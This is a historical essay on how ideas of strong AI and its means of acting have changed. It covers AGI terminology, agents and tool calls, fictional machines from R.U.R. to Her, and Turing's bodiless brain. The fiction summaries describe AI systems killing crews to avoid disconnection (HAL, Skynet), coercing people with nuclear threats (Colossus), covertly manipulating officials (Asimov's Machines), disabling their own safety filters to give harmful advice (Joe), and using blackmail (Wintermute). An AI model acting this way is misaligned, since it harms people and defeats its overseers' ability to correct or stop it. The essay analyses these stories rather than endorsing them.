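# How conceptions of strong AI and of its power to act on the world have changed, 1920–2026

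## The names for strong AI and the ways a machine can act

Most people use "strong AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Such a machine could draft a contract, diagnose a faulty pump and learn a new card game, whereas an ordinary program does one kind of job. Philosophers also use the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, regardless of what it can do. Writers and researchers have described generally intelligent machines since the stage robots of 1920, but they have disagreed about what would make a machine intelligent and how it would affect the world, whether by talking to people, running software or moving a body.

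The names have changed too, usually because somebody found an older one misleading.

### "Artificial intelligence" and "strong AI"

Nilsson (2007), in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, credits the mathematician John McCarthy with coining "artificial intelligence" in 1955. The term comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They based the project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They conceded that computers might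 be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

These are all mental feats, and nothing in the part of the proposal that the four organisers wrote together requires a machine to act on the world around it. Only the personal statements at the end discuss a machine's surroundings. Marvin Minsky wrote that a machine learning by trial and error would make painfully slow progress unless it formed "motor abstractions", general ideas of how its own outputs change what it senses. Such a machine would build a model of its environment and try out solutions inside the model before experimenting outside it. Claude Shannon wanted to start with simple environments, indifferent to the machine rather than hostile, and work up towards chess and theorem proving. His environments were mathematical structures rather than physical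 spaces. McCarthy also thought raw trial and error too slow, but he proposed giving the machine a language in which it could frame conjectures and test them.

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for a thesis he set out to attack, that a computer with the right program really is a mind and really understands. Because this standard is about having a mind, a machine could meet it without ever doing anything useful, or do every job in the economy and still fail it. A looser sense of the term, which has a different origin, is about breadth of ability. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an undated collection of quotations, includes a 2005 passage in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil calls AI "strong" when it has "the full range of human intelligence" and "narrow" when it equals people only at specific tasks.

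### How "artificial general intelligence" came into use

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is in Mark Gubrud's paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud wrote it at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products molecule by molecule with machines that could also copy themselves. He worried that such machines would set off an arms race that no government could stabilize. He argued that advanced AI could have much the same result even if the nanotechnology never worked.

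Under Gubrud's definition, the systems must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

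The setting explains the definition. Gubrud held that people, more than materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how hard it can fight. People tire, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse. A machine that could reason through a problem would do none of this. It could use databases and automated workshops directly, and its owners could copy it instead of schooling each new one for twenty years. Once factories and forces ran themselves, two evenly matched rivals would each fear that the other would start building first. The argument relies on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match human brains at the same cost within a few decades. Gubrud said little about how anyone would write the software, but he was definite about what it would be connected to.

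AI researchers did not notice the paper, and the phrase was invented again. Goertzel (2011) tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, who ran AI companies, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel knew that their working title, "Real AI", would annoy people, since a program that does one thing well is real AI too, so he e-mailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. Peter Voss, another entrepreneur in the circle, told the interviewer Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Both accounts could be true if Legg suggested it and the three then agreed on it. Someone pointed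 out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel only some years later.

Goertzel had two objections to "strong AI", the term Kurzweil used. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Searle had also already given the phrase a technical meaning. Goertzel paraphrased that meaning loosely, as a claim about any machine that behaves as if it had a mind, whereas Searle wrote about a computer running the right program. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of echoing the g factor, the general mental ability that psychologists design IQ tests to measure. Goertzel conceded that all three words in "artificial general intelligence" have faults. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real intelligence is completely general, and nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

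There was also a practical motive. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that its author still updates, writes that mainstream AI turned from general systems to specialised ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, write that by the time of the book, work on general systems had a reputation close to that of perpetual motion. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel told his interviewer that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also wanted to help the wider field. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, for about forty researchers. It convinced Goertzel that many AI researchers wanted to build general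 systems but kept quiet for fear of what their colleagues would think. Yearly conferences followed from 2008. He kept them open to every technical approach because, in his view, earlier talk of human-level AI had tied the goal to one favoured method.

In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin said they were naming a body of work that had no name. In the opening chapter, they called for a program that could solve complex problems in many domains, learn from its surroundings and its teachers, and get better at new kinds of problem with practice. They also warned that people are not all that general, since much of human ability serves social life, sight and movement. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the field's foundations, left the exact definition of the term for the field to work out.

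Wang identifies four readings of the word "general" in AGI. The first is that an AGI can solve every problem there is, a claim that critics attack but no AGI researcher has proposed. The second, which is the popular reading and the one that favours today's language models, is that it can solve every problem humans can solve. The third, used by mathematical theorists, is that it can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve. The fourth comes from Wang's own research, which concerns systems that can at least try any problem they can represent, with no promise of success. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be applying different readings to the same machine.

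### "Human-level AI" and "superintelligence"

"Human-level AI" is the plainest name, and researchers such as McCarthy and Nilsson used it independently of Goertzel's movement. Its weakness is that "level" needs a scale. Some authors measure mental abilities, and others count the jobs a machine could do. The collection *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* shows that people remained unhappy with the choice of names. Yann LeCun, then at the technology company Meta, wrote in 2022 that "human-level AI" should replace "AGI" because human intelligence is very specialised. Pennachin and Goertzel had accepted nearly the same premise but kept "general". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who published a survey of experts' forecasts in 2014, avoided the existing terms because each would have associated their questionnaire with a particular group. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence",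 which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

The philosopher Bostrom defined "superintelligence" in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The human level may be an odd place to draw a line, however. Gubrud guessed in 1997 that AI would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, ahead of people in some respects while still behind in others.

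### Three means of action

None of these names specifies how the machine would affect the world. It could do so in three ways, and unintelligent machines use all three every day.

A machine can act on the world through people, through software and networks, or through a body. When a driver follows a navigation device's instruction to turn left, the device changes the car's direction without touching it. This works only if the driver understands the instruction and agrees to follow it. Through software and networks, a bank's computer can pay the rent on the first of the month without anyone reading a message. A machine can act this way anywhere the network reaches, but only on things that take commands from a computer. A machine with a body, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, can pick up dust without anyone's agreement, but it can act only where it is and only as well as its wheels and brushes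 allow.

A machine can also combine these routes. The same collection quotes a 2024 description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's machine has no physical form "other than living on a computer screen", yet it orders materials, gives directions to people, and controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a machine has physical effects without being embodied, that is, without having sensors and moving parts of its own. Many arguments about strong AI have wrongly inferred that a machine without a body can do nothing physical.

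### Being intelligent, being able to act, being allowed to

Intelligence, the ability to act, and the permission or equipment to act are distinct in machines, as they are in people. A student may know the traffic rules and every street in the city but be unable to steer, and even a skilled driver can't drive a car without the keys. Similarly, a program might explain correctly how to fold a shirt while the robot arm it controls crumples the cloth. Another program might be able to transfer money but have no password to any account. Someone can type in the password in a minute, and the program can then do much more without being any more intelligent.

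The distinction matters most for the systems now in use. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a vast number of internal values that are adjusted during training, mainly by having the model predict the next piece of text. The model itself produces only text, or something similar. Other software makes it an agent by reading its output, carrying out any request written in an agreed form (such as to search the web, change a file or send an email), and feeding the result back so that the model can choose its next step. Engineers call such a request a tool call.

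Researchers can test a model's skill at calling tools separately from its knowledge. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one test that counts a response as correct if the model called no tool when none was necessary, or if it picked the right tools and filled in every detail correctly. The developer or the user decides which tools are available, so the same model may run as a chat window at one time and with access to a company's e-mail at another.

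In the broad sense, an "agent" is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Lassiter and Bent found no accepted definition, and they found that companies emphasize different things. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Their survey sensibly treats interaction with an environment and autonomy as separate dimensions. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner works all afternoon without guidance but can affect only one floor, while a language model that must ask a person before every command has very little autonomy but may have access to the whole internet.

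### Four questions for each conception

Ideas of strong AI can be compared by what their authors counted as intelligence, what the machine had to be able to do, how it was to act, and who was to set its goals. Authors often answered the last question without noticing. Minsky's learning machine of 1955 receives its standard of success or failure from outside. Gubrud's AGI serves a war machine that its owners can order into action "without delay or resistance", although he also reported the argument that machines would eventually escape human control. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that "controls itself autonomously", with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own. Gubrud and Goertzel arrived independently at the term "artificial general intelligence", but Gubrud used it for a tireless subordinate, while Goertzel used it for a program that might have its own reasons to refuse orders.

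## Machines in fiction, from R.U.R. to Her

Fiction had both the tireless subordinate and the machine that refuses orders long before Gubrud and Goertzel wrote about them. Both appear in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that came out in English in 1923. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A playwright or novelist does not have to define intelligence, but must decide what a machine does next, who can stop it and what it wants. Stories are therefore often more explicit than researchers' definitions about how a machine can act.

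### Workers who become soldiers

The robots in Čapek's R.U.R. are made of artificial flesh. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter and spends ten years trying and failing to copy a man with it. Young Rossum, an engineer, leaves out everything a worker can do without, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. His factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand robots at a time, with vats for the livers and brains and a spinning mill for the nerves. Some robots lay bricks. Sulla, a typist, knows four languages and would let the staff cut her open. Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor that robots have "an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul". Intelligence here means memory and skill at work, which the robots have without any wishes of their own.

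The robots in R.U.R. gain power because they are cheap. A robot costs 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. One robot replaces two and a half workmen, so a factory that does not buy robots goes bankrupt. When American workmen smash their replacements, people give the robots guns, and governments then order robots as soldiers. Ten years after the opening scene, robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, and women have stopped having children. The universities petition for a limit on production, but the shareholders refuse, and every government wants a larger army. By the time the robots rise, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. The managers hold out for a few hours behind an electrified railing,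 until the robots take the power station that supplies it.

The characters disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, confesses that he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable. Domin's wife Helena had asked him to give the robots souls, hoping they would not hate people if they were a little more like them. Busman, the business manager, calculates that only one robot in every million was altered, and blames the number of robots instead. He thinks they were bound to become stronger than people some day, and that customers' demand decided how many the factory made. Each explanation is incomplete without the other. Customers' demand does not explain why the rebel leader, Radius, who is one of Gall's altered robots, wants to be "master over people". But a few hundred malcontents could have done little without millions of armed robots trained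 to carry out instructions, and even the rebels' manifesto consists of instructions to kill all mankind and then go back to work.

The robots cannot make more robots because Helena has burned both copies of Rossum's formula. A year after their victory, nine million spindles are turning out cloth that nobody needs, eight million robots have died, and the rest will be gone within twenty years. The survivors beg the last man alive, a builder they spared because he works with his hands, to rediscover the process. One robot explains that they can do anything people show them, but nobody can show them how to make robots. Čapek imagined a machine that was competent at every existing job but useless at research. In the last scene, two of Gall's robots fall in love, which suggests that there may be children after all.

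### Power through advice

Isaac Asimov disliked plots of this kind and called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) traces his Three Laws of Robotics to that worry. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless this would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the others. Young Rossum had tried to build workers with no purposes, but Asimov's manufacturers build purposes in. Even so, as Osawa and colleagues point out, most of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the Laws alone.

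In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in that book, four enormous calculating Machines plan the world's economy, one for each region. They have no arms or legs and command no police. Officials supply the data and carry out the Machines' plans because those plans have ended war and hunger. Nobody can check the Machines' reasoning, because engineers used each generation of Machine to design the next, ten times over.

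Then small things start to go wrong. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine produces too little, and a food plant in China lays off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he proposes to outlaw it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are instead manipulating the people who disobey them. Once a Machine has learned how an executive tends to depart from its advice, it can adjust its next answer so that his departure produces the result it wanted. It can also cause him to fail and lose his post, which in her view is what has happened to the society's members. She thinks the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole and have concluded that humanity needs them in charge.

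Asimov's mechanism depends on the Machines predicting people extremely well, on people continuing to ask for advice, and on facts that somebody can write down. A buyer who grades cotton by pulling at a tuft cannot explain how he does it, so the Machine cannot replace him. The makers supplied the goal, but the Machines decide what it means and do not tell anyone what they have decided. Calvin admits that she is guessing. Her theory would fit a well-run economy and a badly run one equally well, since she can count any failure as part of the plan, so Byerley cannot test it.

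### A machine that answers everyone

Four years earlier, *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946) had given a household appliance the power to act through advice. A "logic" has a screen and keys, and connects by a line to "the tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts. Families use logics for telephone calls, weather forecasts and the children's homework. A flaw too small for any gauge to detect makes one logic, Joe, different from the rest. A family installs Joe on a Saturday night and goes for a drive the next day, leaving it switched on.

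Joe rearranges the relays in the tank and disables the circuits that block improper questions. Every logic in town then offers to explain how to do anything. A man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife, and the screen describes a poison, made from green shoe polish, that kills only blondes. A drunk learns how to sober up in five minutes and gets rich from the patent. A fourteen-year-old boy gets the design for an excellent counterfeiting machine. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours.

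The narrator, a repairman, insists that Joe has nothing against the human race and only "wants to work right". The danger comes from the aims of the people who use Joe. A group of self-styled Superior Men asks about weapons for taking over, and a retired preacher asks how to cure mankind of lust. Somebody usually still has to carry out the advice, for example by mixing the polish into the soup, but the logics keep the bank accounts, so Joe can move money directly through the network.

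When the repairman demands that an engineer shut down the tank, the engineer laughs, because the tank does the computing for every business and carries every call, and people have forgotten how to live without it. Joe, though, is a single set in a family's living room. When the father switches it off on Sunday evening, he unknowingly stops the trouble until his children switch it on again. The repairman eventually asks another logic where to find the one that can do all this. Logics can't give false answers, so it prints the address. Joe can solve almost any problem but has done nothing to protect its own switch, and the repairman unplugs it and puts it in his cellar.

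### Machines at the controls

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), can act directly, without relying on people to follow its advice. It runs the spaceship *Discovery* on a voyage to Jupiter and controls the air, the doors and the pods the crew use outside. It also converses, plays chess and watches through cameras all over the ship. HAL predicts that an antenna part will fail, but the astronauts Bowman and Poole find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It then kills Poole with a pod, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

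The ship serves as HAL's body, but HAL does not control every part of it. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that he can work by hand, and no machinery in the room that holds HAL's memory can stop him. HAL can only reassure, promise and plead while he pulls out the modules. Its goals came from the mission's planners, who told HAL the true purpose of the voyage but hid it from the two men who were awake. The film leaves the cause of the breakdown open. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, attributed it in his novel of the same year to a conflict between the instructions HAL's makers had given it, rather than to a rebellion against them. HAL was designed to report accurately and could not reconcile this with the order to conceal the truth.

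Colossus, in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), has a much cruder power. In the film, the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain with its own reactor so that no enemy can disable it, which also prevents the Americans from doing so. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands to be connected to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments give way in time to stop only one.

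Colossus gets everything else it wants by threat. It cannot build or carry anything, but technicians make it a voice and officials shoot a man on its orders. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has to live under its cameras. The navigation device described earlier works only if the driver agrees to turn left, whereas Colossus makes refusal so dangerous that agreement hardly matters. When engineers secretly try to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance, it detonates warheads in their silos. It still pursues the purpose its makers gave it, to prevent war, but it has concluded that people cannot be both free and at peace.

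James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) gives few details about Skynet, another defence computer. A soldier from the future explains that it was connected to everything, came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that it attacked because its operators had panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet builds machines to hunt the survivors, and it sends one of them, disguised as a man, into the past only because the human resistance has already beaten it. Skynet did most of its killing before this, through its connection to the missiles, although most people remember the metal skeleton with red eyes.

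A military machine could also refuse to help. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence in fiction* cites Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV, a supercomputer that stops helping its owners in war because it considers war illogical. Refusing gives the machine power over its owners even without a weapon, as long as they need it to win.

### Hired people and a voice in the ear

Wintermute, an artificial intelligence in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), acts mostly through people it recruits. It belongs to a rich family and wants to merge with a second AI, Neuromancer. Because an agency called the Turing police exists to stop AIs from making themselves smarter, Wintermute works through a front man called Armitage, a personality it has built in the mind of a ruined army officer. Armitage hires Case, a burnt-out hacker, and pays a clinic to repair his nervous system. The surgeons also leave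 sacs of poison in his arteries, which will undo the repair if he does not finish the job. Wintermute controls people through pay, debt and blackmail, whereas Colossus relies on missiles. Most of those involved do not know at first whom they are working for.

Wintermute can also take over machines, and it kills three Turing officers with equipment that includes a gardening robot. But it needs a human to stand at a terminal in the family's house and speak a password, because its builders made it incapable of knowing the word. Its desire to merge is a compulsion that a member of the family designed into it, and Wintermute cannot say why it has this desire.

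In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an operating system named Samantha influences her user, Theodore, almost entirely through conversation, without weapons or blackmail. Theodore is a lonely man who writes letters for other people. He falls in love with Samantha, and she says that she loves him. She has some use of a network, sorting his e-mail within moments and later persuading a publisher to take a book of his letters. But when she wants a physical relationship, she has to find a woman willing to stand in for her, and Theodore cannot go through with it.

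Samantha depends on Theodore's consent, since he could take out the earpiece at any time, but the two do not depend on each other equally. Late in the film he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she tells him that she is speaking with 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Her makers designed her to grow through experience and evidently set no limit on what she might come to want. In the end all the operating systems choose to leave together. The manufacturer has nothing to threaten them with and, as far as the film shows, does not try to bring them back. Samantha comes closer than any other machine in these stories to the program with feelings of its own that Pennachin and Goertzel called for in 2007.

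### Did fiction move from bodies to networks?

Stories about robots with bodies and stories about disembodied intelligences appeared during the same decades, although a common account of the genre holds that writers turned to the second kind only once computers and networks existed. Asimov began publishing robot stories in 1940. "A Logic Named Joe", in which a machine runs a town's information network, appeared in 1946, when electronic computers were still rare and filled whole rooms. In 1984, *Neuromancer*, which features disembodied AIs, and *The Terminator*, which features a humanoid robot, appeared within months of each other.

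An earlier case is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and depend for everything on a worldwide system that they come to worship, until it fails. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) lists it among stories of AI without a body and dates it to 1928, when Forster reprinted it in a collection, but it first appeared in 1909, eleven years before *R.U.R.* Forster's Machine may not count as a mind, since it is more like a utility than like HAL, so *A Logic Named Joe* is the safer example.

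Both kinds of power appear in stories far older than electronics. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. According to the Royal Society, medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were reputed to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. Talos acts by force, as Čapek's soldiers do, and the head acts by giving answers, as Joe does. A few well-chosen titles can refute the idea that one type replaced the other, but it would take a count of stories by decade to show whether disembodied machines became more common over the century.

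### Studies of many works at once

Researchers have looked at much larger collections, though mostly with other questions in mind. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
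| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against us |

Cave and Dihal argue that control determines which side of a pair people get. The scheme fits *R.U.R.* well. Domin wants to free everyone from labour but makes people superfluous, and the governments that buy robot armies to dominate each other get an uprising. *Her* belongs in the third row. But the categories concern what people want from machines, so they do not distinguish how machines act. Čapek's marching infantry and Skynet's missiles both count as an uprising, although a government would have to guard against them quite differently.

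Osawa and colleagues come closer to the question of means. After discussions with fifteen members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, they formed a panel of six critics and one writer to help settle the criteria. They then selected 115 fictional AI systems, looking for diversity of intelligence, social aspects and the extension of human intelligence. They rated each system on nine characteristics and looked for groups using clustering, which puts similar cases together, and principal component analysis, which compresses many ratings into a few underlying dimensions. They found four groups: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles and equipment, and infrastructure. The groups can be plotted on two axes, intelligence and humanity.

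Asimov's Machines would fit under infrastructure, and Sulla among the humanlike characters. Because the team chose its cases for variety, the size of each group is weak evidence of how common that type is in fiction. The four groups suggest that a body is one of several forms writers can give a machine, even if it is the one audiences see most.

The Royal Society had reached that last point through four workshops, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 experts from universities, the media, business and politics attended. The resulting report concentrates on the English-speaking West. It summarises discussions and does not claim to be a systematic review, so its statement that humanlike bodies dominate rests on informed judgement rather than measurement.

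Its explanations are still persuasive. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligences in human form. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. Film and television need parts for actors to play, which would explain why the faceless Skynet needed a Terminator. The report adds that British news media favour pictures of the Terminator for articles on AI safety. It warns that a focus on humanoid robots can draw attention away from problems with less visually striking systems, and that a debate about jobs is misguided if it considers only robots that replace workers one for one.

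An analysis of subtitles from more than 100,000 films, presented at the workshops, found that control, or the loss of it, recurs as a theme in films about artificial intelligence. But fictional relationships between humans and AI are not always hostile. The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* examined films, animation, literature and games, and found AI in the roles of tool, supporter, companion and sometimes equal partner.

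None of these collections shows how stories affect their audiences. A 2026 literature review, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, concludes that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for AI and robots, but that its effect on the general public is complex and depends heavily on context.

### Influence between writers and researchers

Leinster's logics closely resemble home computers with a search engine and a chatbot, but the resemblance is no evidence that any engineer had read the story. Better evidence comes from people who have said what influenced them, and Osawa and colleagues collected several such cases. The virtual-reality researcher Masahiko Inami credited the optical camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell*, a Japanese science fiction series, with inspiring the use of reflective material to make objects look transparent. Another researcher,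 Jun Rekimoto, worked on JackIn, a system that lets one person see from another's viewpoint and is named after a phrase in *Neuromancer*. The robot manufacturer iRobot took its name from Asimov's book.

Inami credited a story with a technical idea, which is stronger evidence of influence than a company's name. The name shows only that the founders knew a book and expected customers to like the allusion. Similarly, the evidence for *Her* shows that the film influenced how OpenAI wanted its product to sound and be seen, but not how the underlying model worked. On the day in May 2024 when OpenAI presented a new talking version of ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced Samantha in the film, then disclosed that Altman had asked her to voice the system and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew a voice that many listeners found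 similar to hers, and said that it belonged to another actress.

Among fictional ideas about machines, Asimov's Laws have had the most influence outside fiction. Osawa and colleagues report that Chiba University in Japan and the South Korean government both drew on them in charters for robots. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to the Laws. She finds this "slightly terrifying" because they are a storytelling device. Her objection is sound, since Asimov needed rules that would go wrong in interesting ways. In the same article, the anthropologist Beth Singler goes further, saying that the narrow range of people who write AI stories directly influences researchers and their work. That may be true, but a handful of names and charters is not enough to establish it.

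In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues examined how computer scientists refer to fictional robots in their papers, a subject they considered almost unstudied. Osawa and colleagues note that technical papers occasionally mention Skynet as a negative vision of AI. Such a citation may be only a convenient example, so it is weaker evidence than Inami's account of his own work.

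Laboratories have also influenced writers. Microsoft showed several authors its research and commissioned stories from them for a free anthology, *Future Visions*. The novelists Satoshi Hase and Taiyo Fujii joined the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, where writers and researchers presumably influenced each other.

The best-known case is *2001*, for which Kubrick took advice on computers from Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, and the statistician I. J. Good. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. In Clarke's novel, Minsky and Good discover in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, and HAL's brain is a product of that discovery. As Bowman disconnects it, HAL sings "Daisy Bell", a song Clarke had heard a computer sing at Bell Labs in 1962.

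Good had worked with the mathematician Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and the novel also mentions Turing. Clarke's narrator says Turing had already settled whether HAL can really think: a machine was thinking if people could converse with it at length without being able to tell its replies from a person's. The narrator adds that HAL could easily pass this test.

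## Turing's thinking machine without a body, 1948–1951

Clarke's narrator was loosely describing a test that Turing published in 1950. In 1948, Turing had written a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for his employer, the National Physical Laboratory in England, explaining why a thinking machine might need hardly any body. The report was not published until long after his death in 1954, so many early AI researchers never saw it.

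### A brain "more or less without a body"

Turing divided machines into two kinds. "Controlling" machinery, such as a telephone, deals only with information, and its physical effects can be as small as the engineer likes. "Active" machinery, such as a bulldozer, has to produce a definite physical effect. Turing classed both computers and the brain as controlling. Because the brain sends signals and the muscles do the physical work, building an artificial brain requires a machine that handles signals well.

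Turing had not proved that a brain could become intelligent without a body to learn through, and he did not claim to have. He thought the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine was probably to build a whole person out of machinery. Engineers could already imitate small parts of a person, using a microphone for an ear and a television camera for an eye. They could go on replacing parts until they had a robot with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, motorised hands and an electronic brain. This method is presumably attractive because it leaves out nothing that might matter.

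Turing set aside the idea of building a complete robot for practical reasons. He argued that with the parts available in 1948 it would be immense, even if its brain stayed in one place and controlled the body from a distance. To find things out for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, where it would seriously endanger the public. It would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He proposed instead to see what a machine brain could do with, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing.

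### Turing's five fields in 2026

Turing suggested five fields for a brain without a body: games (chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker), learning languages, translating them, cryptography, and mathematics. He preferred games and cryptography because they require little contact with the outside world. A chess machine, for example, only has to see the position and announce its move. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it is the most human, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and moving about. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, credits the list with anticipating much of AI's first decade, although he prefers the route Turing rejected, which was to give the machine a body.

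Machines without bodies have since done well in all five fields. Of Turing's four games, bridge took them the longest. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In March 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, outscored eight world bridge champions in Paris, though only at playing the cards, not at bidding. Researchers now also test AI systems on games whose rules they are not given, as in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

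In July 2022 Meta released a single model that translates directly between any two of 200 languages, though much better for some than for others. Language learning has gone further than Turing expected. In early 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and a few hundred example sentences of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model, which has no body, then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It did not learn as a child does, because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text in other languages.

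In 2019 the German researcher Aron Gohr trained a neural network to spot statistical traces in the output of Speck, a cipher designed at the US National Security Agency. He used it to attack a version of Speck with half the usual number of rounds, and the attack needed far less computation than earlier published ones. By 2026 general-purpose models were also finding new results in cryptography.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups confirmed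 it the next day. Turing had used the Manchester computer in 1950 in the hope of finding a counterexample to the hypothesis, but found none.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that Alpöge chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was delighted that the problem had been solved, but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Turing had foreseen something like this in a 1951 talk. He said that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

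These successes support Turing's bet that a brain without a body could excel in his five fields. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because he picked fields that require little contact with the world. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

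### The imitation game

The 1948 report ends with a small experiment, and Turing had already tried a version of it. A weak chess player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either another weak player or someone mechanically following a written chess program, and the first player may find it hard to tell which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the chess with conversation and offered the new test as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?"

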